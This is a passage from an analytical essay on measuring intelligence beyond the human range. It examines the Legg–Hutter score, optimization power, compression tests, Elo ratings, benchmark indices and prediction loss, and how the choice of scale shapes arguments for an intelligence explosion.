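Even with an agreed reference machine, the formula's preference for simplicity needs justification. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and good decisions but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. They write that people differ enormously in what they call simple, and that superintelligent machines might too. They also know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Nature contains simple things, such as particles and molecules, alongside the complex things they form, such as galaxies and mammals.

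The complaint about vagueness applies less to the formula than to the slogan, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once we choose a machine. But people who disagree about what is simple could each choose a machine that suits them, so they would still disagree about which machine to use.

Legg and Hutter use an example to argue that the more intelligent choice can have the worse outcome. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player will say yes without much thought, not knowing that the man intends to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter maintain that yes is still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knows.

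Most of us would agree, but perhaps because we know a good deal about games, money and how rarely players shoot each other, rather than because the rule "yes always pays" is shorter than "yes pays twelve times and then kills you". That experience would favour the same answer even if the second rule were shorter. An agent with no experience would have only the weights to go on, and it is hard to see what would make one set of weights correct.

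Dominitz and Manski prefer to judge choices by decision theory. A decision maker should discard any option that another dominates across possible situations, which take the place of tasks here. Several options usually remain, and in their view there are reasonable ways to choose among them but no single best way. Two agents could therefore act differently and both be reasonable, even though one would usually have a higher Legg–Hutter score and so count as more intelligent. Defenders of the score can correctly reply that infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so some must count for more than others, but these don't have to be the simplest ones.

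### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in 2008 that needs no list of environments. In a blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, he suggested asking how small a target an agent has hit. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

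An outcome in the best half has 1 bit, one in the best quarter has 2, and one in the best 1/1024 has 10, because 1024 is 2¹⁰.

A driver with ten parcels to deliver can visit the addresses in 3,628,800 different orders. If each order takes a different time, a driver who finds one of the 3,543 fastest scores about 10 bits. Finding the fastest scores 21.8 bits, the maximum for this task. A superintelligence could reach that maximum, but so could a person with a computer.

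The number of bits depends on a preference order. A driver who wants to see the sea may take a slow route with the finest views, so the same journey scores 1 bit for speed and 15 for scenery. To measure an unfamiliar AI this way, we would need to know what it was trying to do, because otherwise a system with strange aims could look incompetent.

Optimization power also depends on a baseline. The driver's 10 bits assume that all orders of delivery are equally likely. If we instead compare the route with those that experienced drivers choose, half of them may be just as good, and the figure falls to 1 bit. When the baseline is people, optimization power is a percentile in another form, and it can't show how far an AI is ahead of the best human. Using all possible outcomes as the baseline extends the scale past the best human to the best result the task allows. But most real problems don't come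 with a set of equally likely outcomes, and nobody knows how to count, for example, the possible ways of running a hospital.

Bits add across unrelated tasks. Hitting a one-in-1,024 target in each of two such tasks is as improbable as hitting a single one-in-1,048,576 target, and both come to 20 bits. But twice the bits doesn't mean twice as good, since a 20-bit driving route might be only three minutes faster than a 10-bit one. Bits also don't separate skill from luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in eight million has achieved about 23 bits, so a fair assessment would need many results.

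Yudkowsky also wanted to divide optimization power by the resources the agent used. Legg and Hutter disagreed with others who had included efficiency in the definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent. The two approaches could therefore rank a huge data centre and a laptop differently, even if both solved the same problems.

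### A test built on compression

Kolmogorov complexity has also inspired tests that researchers can run. An early one, the C-Test, asked people to continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j" and graded each question's difficulty with a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. In June 2026 a group led by Hector Zenil of King's College London published a more ambitious version in *Nature Communications*. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, describes it as a test for artificial superintelligence. The test measures how well a system can find the rule behind some data, express it compactly and use it to predict what comes next.

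In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil explained the interest in compression. Astronomers recorded the positions of planets for centuries before anyone found laws for calculating them, and those laws are a compressed version of the records. Zenil's working definition of superintelligence is a system that performs this kind of abstraction flawlessly and predicts everything that isn't random.

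The group estimates the complexity of short sequences by running a very large number of small programs and seeing what they produce, and it breaks longer objects into blocks. It used the test in several ways:

- Models built for forecasting had to predict the last digit of a binary sequence. On sequences with a hidden recursive rule, Lag-Llama was right 70 percent of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin. On random sequences all the models did little better than guess, as they should.
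- Chatbots had to write a formula or model that would generate a given sequence of numbers. As the sequences became more complex, the answers grew longer and less structured, and sometimes a model simply gave back the sequence.
- Chatbots also had to find several different ways to produce the same sequence. Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 did relatively well, and the models from Meta and Mistral did consistently worse.

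The leading language models beat most others on several tasks, but the latest versions often did worse than their predecessors, and all were far from the theoretical optimum. A hybrid of a neural network and explicit symbolic rules beat the specialised forecasting models on a simplified problem. Zenil told Nautilus that developers may be tuning new models to do well on tests designed around human intelligence.

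These results cover only number sequences and fairly old models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 both date from 2024, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A newer model could also do worse on such sequences and be much better at most other work. The group used its own measure of complexity as the gold standard, and the winning hybrid was based on the same principles, so its success partly shows that the method is consistent with itself. The measure also requires a family of small programs to run, so someone must again choose a reference machine.

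The test gives even less evidence about whether any of these systems is smarter than a person. It measures how far a model is from a perfect score, and a model that is far from perfect may still be far ahead of everyone alive. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't expect people to do well on the prediction tasks, and they call for more experiments to find out.

Other evidence about compression is more favorable to language models. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a model trained only on text, to compress pieces of photographs. It reduced them to 48 percent of their original size, which was better than PNG, a format designed for images. The model was therefore doing more than recalling its training text. But the 48 percent figure leaves out the size of the model, whose 70 billion parameters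 take up far more space than the pictures. Kolmogorov complexity would include them, because it counts the whole program. Prediction loss, which AI companies use to track their models, is closely related to compression.

One advantage of *SuperARC* for systems beyond the human range is that a computer can check the answers. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) proposes another definition that doesn't mention people, which is the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. A system passes if chosen judges can't tell its examples from the originals. Ng recognises that judges can't verify differences smaller than their own margin of error. If human judges can't tell two systems' sonnets from Shakespeare's, the systems tie, although one may be much better.

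### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, would give up on measuring general ability. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that not even people are generally intelligent. They say Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other people, and that programs that play far better are no longer particularly hard to write. They think we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied, much as Deutsch argues, that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

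Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is a proposed concept, defined as the capacity to learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Its measure is how quickly a system acquires new skills, which doesn't require an ever longer list of things the system can already do.

Some critics dismiss the Legg–Hutter definition as not feasible, since no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already replied to that argument in 2007. Unlike the theorem's standard versions, their score doesn't treat all problems alike. The point about finite resources is sound, but it shows only that no agent will reach the top of the scale. The scale could still measure agents below the top, just as we can measure runners'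 speed although none of them gets near the speed of light.

The Legg–Hutter score also takes account of learning, since an agent enters each environment without knowing the rules and loses reward until it works them out. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that averages 0.2 while it explores for 80 rounds, then earns 1.0 in every later round. The quick learner leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. A test that measured only learning speed would favour the quick learner, unless agents had to earn more than 0.9 per round to finish it.

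Time has a true zero, so "learned it in half the time" is a meaningful ratio, which most measures of intelligence don't provide. But learning speed can be measured in several units, such as hours or practice games. A program that plays a million practice games in an hour has learned quickly in hours but slowly in games. A person who played five games a day would need more than 500 years to play as many. The result also depends on what the learner already knew. Someone who speaks Spanish will learn Portuguese faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, but that doesn't show that the Spanish speaker is more adaptable.

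Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks count as useful. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria and regard the choice as largely separate from their argument. But comparing systems depends heavily on that choice. If one system learns chemistry faster and another learns law faster, someone again has to decide how much weight each ability gets. For tasks that people can do, the proposal keeps a human standard, since timing stops when the system outperforms humans. For tasks that no human can do, such as navigating by echoes as well as a bat, examiners would have to choose a target themselves before they could start timing.

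## Scores from contests and tests between machines

When no human can serve as the standard, machines can be measured against each other. Chess is the clearest case. Programs passed the best human players decades ago and have kept improving, and the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for human tournaments still ranks them. Elo's system places a program that no human could ever match at a finite distance above us, whereas a percentile scale would place it infinitely far above.

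### How the chess scale passes the best human

The system turns the difference between two ratings into a prediction. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, and player A's expected score per game against player B is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. Players with equal ratings expect 50 percent each. If A leads by 400 points, the power of ten is 1/10 and A expects 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. If A leads by 800 points, the figure is 1/1.01, or about 99 percent. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain points, and those who do worse lose them.

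Suppose a human champion has a rating of 2,850. Program X scores 91 percent against the champion, which puts X at 3,250, and program Y scores 91 percent against X, which puts Y at 3,650. The formula predicts that Y would score 99 percent against the champion, although the two have never played each other. A better program can then get its rating by playing Y, and the scale continues as long as somebody builds stronger players.

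Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882, from 2014, is the human record. The enthusiasts who run tournaments between programs rate the best versions of Stockfish at about 3,600 or higher. At face value, Stockfish leads by more than 700 points and would be expected to score at least 98 percent against Carlsen at his peak.

Elo points form an interval scale, so it means nothing to call a 3,600 player 25 percent better than a 2,882 player. But each 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's score to the weaker player's by ten, so a lead of 800 means 100 to 1 and a lead of 1,600 means 10,000 to 1. In chess, Son's "10,000 times" could therefore have an exact meaning, and in that sense Carlsen at his peak was 10,000 times better than a club player rated 1,282. The ratio doesn't measure how much deeper Carlsen sees into a position, because a modest advantage on each move,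 repeated over forty moves, can decide nearly every game.

### Where the ratings stop working

Game results determine only the rating differences between players who are connected by a chain of games. Adding 300 points to every program's rating would leave the predictions for games between programs unchanged. Only games between people and programs can place the programs' ratings relative to people's, and top players now have little reason to play serious matches against the best programs. The old matches were short. Deep Blue's 3½ to 2½ win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 implies a rating lead of 58 points, but if one of its wins had been a draw, the implied lead would have been zero.

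A 100-game match today between the best human and the best program would have a different problem. If the program won every game, the rating lead that best fits the result would be infinite, and a single draw would reduce it to about 920 points. The measured gap would therefore depend on whether a very rare event happened once or not at all. So the figure of 700 points is best read as a convention adopted by the list-keepers, though nobody doubts that the program is stronger.

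Frequent draws shrink the rating gaps between the strongest programs. Suppose the better of two programs wins two games out of 100 from the normal starting position and draws the rest. Its score is 51 percent, which gives it a lead of only seven rating points. Organisers get more decisive games by starting from unbalanced positions and letting each program play both sides. From those positions the same program might win 30 games, lose 10 and draw 60, which would raise its lead to 70 points without any change in either program.

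The rules of chess also limit how high ratings can go. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. A program that drew half its games against a perfect opponent and lost the other half would be rated only 191 points lower than that opponent. A mind that understood chess far better than Stockfish might therefore be rated very few points higher.

Elo's system also gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle. If A scores 70 percent against B, B scores 70 percent against C and C scores 70 percent against A, all three end up with the same rating and the formula predicts 50 percent for each pairing. Differences in playing style can produce such a cycle, just as differences in mathematics, translation and planning produced the earlier one. Go programs rated above all humans have lost to much weaker opponents. A rating summarises a player's results against past opponents,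 so it may be a poor guide to results against an opponent who plays differently.

### Questions as opponents

Most tasks have no opponent, but a question can serve as one. Chess websites already rate puzzles, which gain points when people fail to solve them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, works similarly. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty, and a computer estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

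Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar method to benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. The research group Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α, the slope, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

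The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. For example, suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. On the easy test, a weak model scores 50 percent and a middling model scores 88 percent, which puts the middling model two units above the weak one. On the hard test, the middling model scores 27 percent, one unit below the test's difficulty, and a strong model scores 73 percent, one unit above it. The strong model is therefore two units above the middling model and four above the weak one. This comparison depends on the middling model, which links the two tests as program X linked program Y to the champion.

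Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They used each model's average on a whole benchmark, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. They note a drawback of this method, which is that splitting a benchmark in two gives its questions about twice the weight, as splitting the planning test did in the example with three tests.

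### What one unit means

The scores do not determine a zero or a unit, so Ho and colleagues chose them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77, and its later reasoning models o1 and o3 score 2.28 and 2.51. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the same three models score 127, 142.5 and 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026. The ratio between o3 and GPT-4o is 1.42 on the first scale and 1.17 on the second, so these ratios are meaningless. But on both scales the step from GPT-4o to o1 is a little over twice the step from o1 to o3, as expected of an interval scale.

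The intervals still depend on the assumption that scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which makes going from 50 to 73 percent as large a step as going from 73 to 88. If we stretched the upper part of the capability scale, so that the best models moved further apart, and bent every benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same. The logistic curve is a reasonable choice, and a single curve shape fits many different tests fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81 percent of the variation on average. But a good fit cannot show that equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability, just as the normal curve could not show this for IQ.

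Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 2.6 is not very informative by itself and suggest two ways to interpret it. The first is to compare it with the scores of familiar models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so people who have used both have some sense of the size of a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump", and the small reasoning model o1-mini is about half a jump above GPT-4. But nobody can say what a system two jumps beyond the best current model would be able to do. The second way is to convert scores into METR's time horizons, with which the index correlates strongly. Each additional unit on the index corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

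Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. As a rough check, we can extend their trend from October 2025 to November 2026 and convert the result using the second translation. This predicts a best horizon of about 39 hours, with a range of 26 to 63 from the uncertainty in the yearly gain alone. METR's figure that November was up to 27 hours, on a new set of tasks. This gives some support to Genewein and colleagues, who call joined benchmarks a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities, but only for extrapolating by a year between two measures that both rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

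### When every test is too easy

An index of this kind needs tests that the best models partly fail. Suppose the hardest available benchmark has 1,000 questions, a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 8 should get about seven questions wrong, and a model with a capability of 11 should get them all right. That three-unit gap is nearly three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it changes only seven answers. Ten mistakes in the answer key, which is common enough, would hide the difference. The fitting method would still give a score to a model with full marks on everything, because it includes a small penalty for extreme values, but that penalty would largely determine the score.

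Likewise, when every model fails a new test, the scores show only that the test is very hard. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

Harder tests extend the scale only if they overlap with the old ones. If one generation of models fails every question on a new test and the next generation answers them all, no model with an intermediate score connects the two, and the size of the jump stays unknown. Someone also has to write the questions, whereas a stronger chess program is automatically a harder test for other programs. Examiners who want questions beyond human ability need problems whose answers a computer can check, such as open conjectures that require formal proofs, and they cannot know beforehand how hard such a problem is or whether it has a solution.

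### Is there a general factor, and is it ours?

The index gives each model one capability number, which Ho and colleagues say is an oversimplification. It works better than one might expect for systems with such uneven profiles, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues report that Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data by finding the weighted mixtures of scores along which models differ most. Two mixtures accounted for most of the variation. The first corresponded roughly to the index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Consistent with this, the index underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and overestimated several Claude models on one involving images.

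People's test scores are correlated in the same way. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, and IQ tests are largely an attempt to measure it. This similarity is not enough to conclude that language models have *g* too, or that a superintelligence would simply have more of it.

A common factor describes how the members of one group differ from each other, though, and the reasons for those differences vary between groups. If every child in a school were tested on spelling, arithmetic and sprinting, and had their feet measured, all four measures would rise together. A single factor would account for most of the variation, because the children range in age from five to eleven. Within one class, spelling and foot size are almost unrelated. A collection of AI models from several years is like the whole school. Adults don't differ from each other in any comparable way, but later models usually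 had more computing power, more data and better training methods than earlier ones, and these improve scores on many benchmarks at once.

The two factors also depend on different tests. A test contributes nothing to *g* if all adults get full marks on it, however hard it is for machines, and the same applies to the models' factor when every model passes. If both factors measured the same quantity, a model that equalled a person on one set of tests should roughly equal that person on others. The uneven profiles of AI systems are evidence that it often does not.

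The one-class problem matters most for the comparisons people care about, those between the best models. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 units apart. When models are this close, a special strength in coding or vision can easily outweigh the difference in their general scores.

### Rating the task instead of the population

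Lexin Zhou and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025), measure ability without relying on a single number or a sample of test-takers. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which describes how much a task demands of one thing, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. The levels run from 0, meaning no demand, to "5+". A language model reads each question and assigns its levels. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Together these abilities form a profile, which a user can compare with the demands of a new question to predict whether the system will answer it correctly.

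These levels depend on human populations much less than an IQ score does. If everyone became twice as quick at algebra, IQ norms would need revision, but an algebra question would keep its level because the rubric's wording would still fit it. The wording itself does refer to people in places. For example, the knowledge rubrics explain their levels using stages of education, which a machine doesn't have.

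This works well inside the human range but helps less above it. No stage of schooling follows graduate study, so a doctoral exam question and a problem that no specialist has been able to solve could both be rated 5+. The rubrics' writers could add more levels, but they would have to describe demands that no person has met and justify treating the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 2 to 3.

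### Prediction loss

Prediction loss is a widely used measure that has a unit and can be calculated without measuring human performance. A language model reads text in tokens, which are pieces a few characters long, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The model's prediction loss, which OpenAI also calls log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over a large body of text, and lower is better.

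In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed that developers use loss to compare models and to agree on limits. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on text held back from training. The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. With natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the newest model. A lower loss also means that a model can compress text further. A file of a million tokens would take up about 1.43 million bits with GPT-3.5 and 1.10 million with the newest model, a saving of 23 percent.

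That ratio is meaningful for file sizes, but it has several problems as a measure of intelligence, most of which Pachocki acknowledges. Some of what a text contains is unpredictable, such as an arbitrary choice of name, so the loss cannot reach zero, and nobody knows the minimum. If the minimum were 0.6, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59 percent of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.3, only a third. Pachocki also expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so the same fall would not always represent the same gain in intelligence.

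Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text. A model that uses longer tokens has more to predict per token, so its loss per token is higher even if it compresses the text equally well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokens and test text. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, suggested that other companies report bits per byte, which would remove the dependence on tokens.

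The score would still depend on the text. OpenAI uses its own computer code as the test text, and warns that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Two models could rank differently on a different text. Someone has to choose the text, just as someone has to choose the reference machine for the Legg–Hutter score.

### What a fall in loss says about being smarter

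The best argument for the measure is that good prediction can require understanding. A model may have to work through a proof to predict its last line, or through a program to predict its output. Pachocki points out that new abilities came with each fall in loss: fluent conversation with GPT-3.5, useful step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4, and new mathematics below 0.8. But he also says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

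Part of the reason is that loss is averaged over all tokens. Imagine a text of 1,000 tokens in which one token depends on a real insight and the rest are routine. A model that raises its probability for that one token from 1 to 99 percent lowers its average loss by only 0.0046. Another model could achieve the same reduction by raising its probability for each routine token, such as a variable name or punctuation mark, from 50 to about 50.2 percent. Most people would call only the first model smarter.

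Loss also leaves out much of how companies now make models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it measures only the raw model from the first stage of training, called pretraining. Reinforcement learning, the second stage, rewards a model for successful work such as solving science problems or writing code, and it can make the finished system much more capable without changing the loss of the model it started from. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit on development. IT之家 reports the comparison that Kaplan made with OpenAI's models:

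| Model | Prediction loss | Anthropic's version of the capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but their index scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

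Loss is still a valid measure of the raw model, but the index measures the finished product, so "GPT-4.5 is more capable than o3" can be true of the raw models and false of the finished products. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A lower loss is good evidence that one model will be smarter than another if both then get the same further training, but much weaker evidence if their further training differs.

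The measures also differ on when progress sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that much of the change came from OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then applying two years of delayed research and spare computing power at once. thezvi mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the change in slope is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it has little text held back from training.

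Models improved a great deal during the slow years on that curve. thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and attributes the progress in between almost entirely to reasoning and other training after the first stage. On the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, progress instead sped up in April 2024, when the yearly gain of the best models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But when their method was tested on simulated data, it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time even though progress in the data was steady. Epoch AI later found an acceleration on several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared, but none on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

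## What claims of growing intelligence need from the scale

Prediction loss and the benchmark index disagree about when AI progress sped up. Such disagreements matter for the best-known argument that superintelligence will arrive, because its conclusion is about pace. I. J. Good sketched the argument in 1965, directly after defining his ultraintelligent machine. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers fills in the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

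1. Someone builds a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design a better machine than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. The second machine is a better designer still and can design a third, and so on.
6. Intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

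The first five steps require only that the machines can be ranked, because each has to be better than the one before, but not by any particular amount. Step 6 is about a rate, because an explosion requires large improvements in a short time. An endless line of better machines would not be an explosion if each took a century to design, or if the improvements soon became too small to notice.

Step 4 also changes the reference point. Good's machine surpasses any one person, but AI systems are designed by companies with thousands of staff and a great deal of software. A machine could be a better designer than each of those people and still be unable to match what they built together. The argument needs a machine that outperforms the whole organisation.

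### The same machines on three scales

Suppose engineers release one machine a year, each better than the last, and three examiners score them.

| Machine | First scale | Second scale | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |
| E | 16 | 4 | 0.9375 |

Suppose three examiners rank the same machines in the same order but score them on different scales. On the first scale, intelligence doubles every year, which is exponential growth. The second scale is the base-2 logarithm of the first, so intelligence rises in a straight line. On the third, each gain is half the one before, and no machine ever reaches 1. A ranking has no growth rate, so if the ranking is all we know, "intelligence is growing exponentially" and "AI has hit diminishing returns" both describe the choice of scale as much as the machines.

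Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that researchers sometimes describe chess programs as improving only linearly, in contrast to other kinds of AI. They are using Elo ratings, which are a logarithm of the odds of beating a given opponent. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year improves those odds by about 33 percent a year. Its progress is linear in points but exponential in odds, and Ord sees no clear reason to call either description the right one.

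Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and they ask whether capabilities will grow linearly or exponentially as a result. They expect linear growth to be slow, but that is true only if each unit of capability is small. If one unit separates a model that can write a short program from a model that can run a software company, one unit a year is very fast.

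### What survives a change of scale

Some claims about growth depend less on the choice of scale. Suppose that the first improvement takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before it. An unlimited number of improvements would then fit into two years. Scores on both scales would pass every finite number in that time, because even the second scale's 1, 2, 3, 4 eventually passes every number. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that taking logarithms never creates or removes such a singularity, although it can turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential or slower growth.

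Even a singularity can disappear when the scale is changed in a way that preserves the order. On the third scale in the table, the scores stay below 1 however fast the machines arrive. Ord gives the practical example of a system whose average time between failures rises to infinity. Similarly, if a system's success rate rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, its average number of attempts per failure is 2 after five years, 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 years and infinite after ten. The system has only stopped failing at one kind of task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so an infinite horizon would not imply infinite intelligence, or even human-level intelligence in general.

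### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition compares two gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale. He concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. He therefore considers only measures that fit our intuitive judgements well enough. This excludes some absurd scales, but our intuition developed for comparing people, and we probably can't use it to judge whether one superhuman machine is 10 percent or 50 percent more intelligent than another.

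The percentages matter because the argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no successor is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first machine. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he finds some version of proportionality plausible.

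Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't use the concept of intelligence. It needs two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, so that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more again. H is a capacity we care about that rises with G. Programming ability might be G, and some kind of scientific reasoning might be H. If people can build a system with more G than they have, and nothing stops the process, both capacities explode. Marcus Hutter remarks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that Chalmers thereby "cleverly circumvents a proper discussion or definition of intelligence".

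Chalmers defines self-amplification by ratios, so measuring G requires a ratio scale. For H, he requires only that enough G will produce a higher level of H than any given level, so it is enough to be able to rank levels of H. We could therefore conclude that machines will surpass any given level of scientific reasoning even if we had no unit for measuring it.

But the premise about G is too easy to satisfy if we are free to choose the scale. A series of programming systems, each designing the next, might pass 50, 75, 87.5 and then 93.75 percent of a set of tasks. Their gains shrink on this scale, but if we count tasks per failure, they score 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each system then creates one twice as good as itself, so the capacity amplifies itself as Chalmers requires. The later steps might still do nothing for medicine or physics, so the difficulty is now in showing that H keeps rising with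 G. Chalmers suggests in passing that we might also require the numbers to match degrees of the capacity. That would rule out this choice of scale, but we would first have to know how to measure degrees of programming ability.

Chalmers accepts that the link between the capacities is an open question, and that abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines. He replies that the link has to hold only for some type of system we could build, and that a brilliant designer that lacked H could still create systems that had it. Both points are reasonable, but they show only how the link could hold. Chalmers expects that if an explosion fails to happen, the most likely cause will be motivation, because people or machines might decide not to build the next system.

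### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense as a concept and that machines may approach the human level. Thorstad disputes the assumption about growth. Advocates of the hypothesis expect machines to quickly become many times more intelligent than people. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, this takes 18 months.

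Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. First, such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Third, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Fourth, physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat chips give off, eventually stop most kinds of rapid growth. Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

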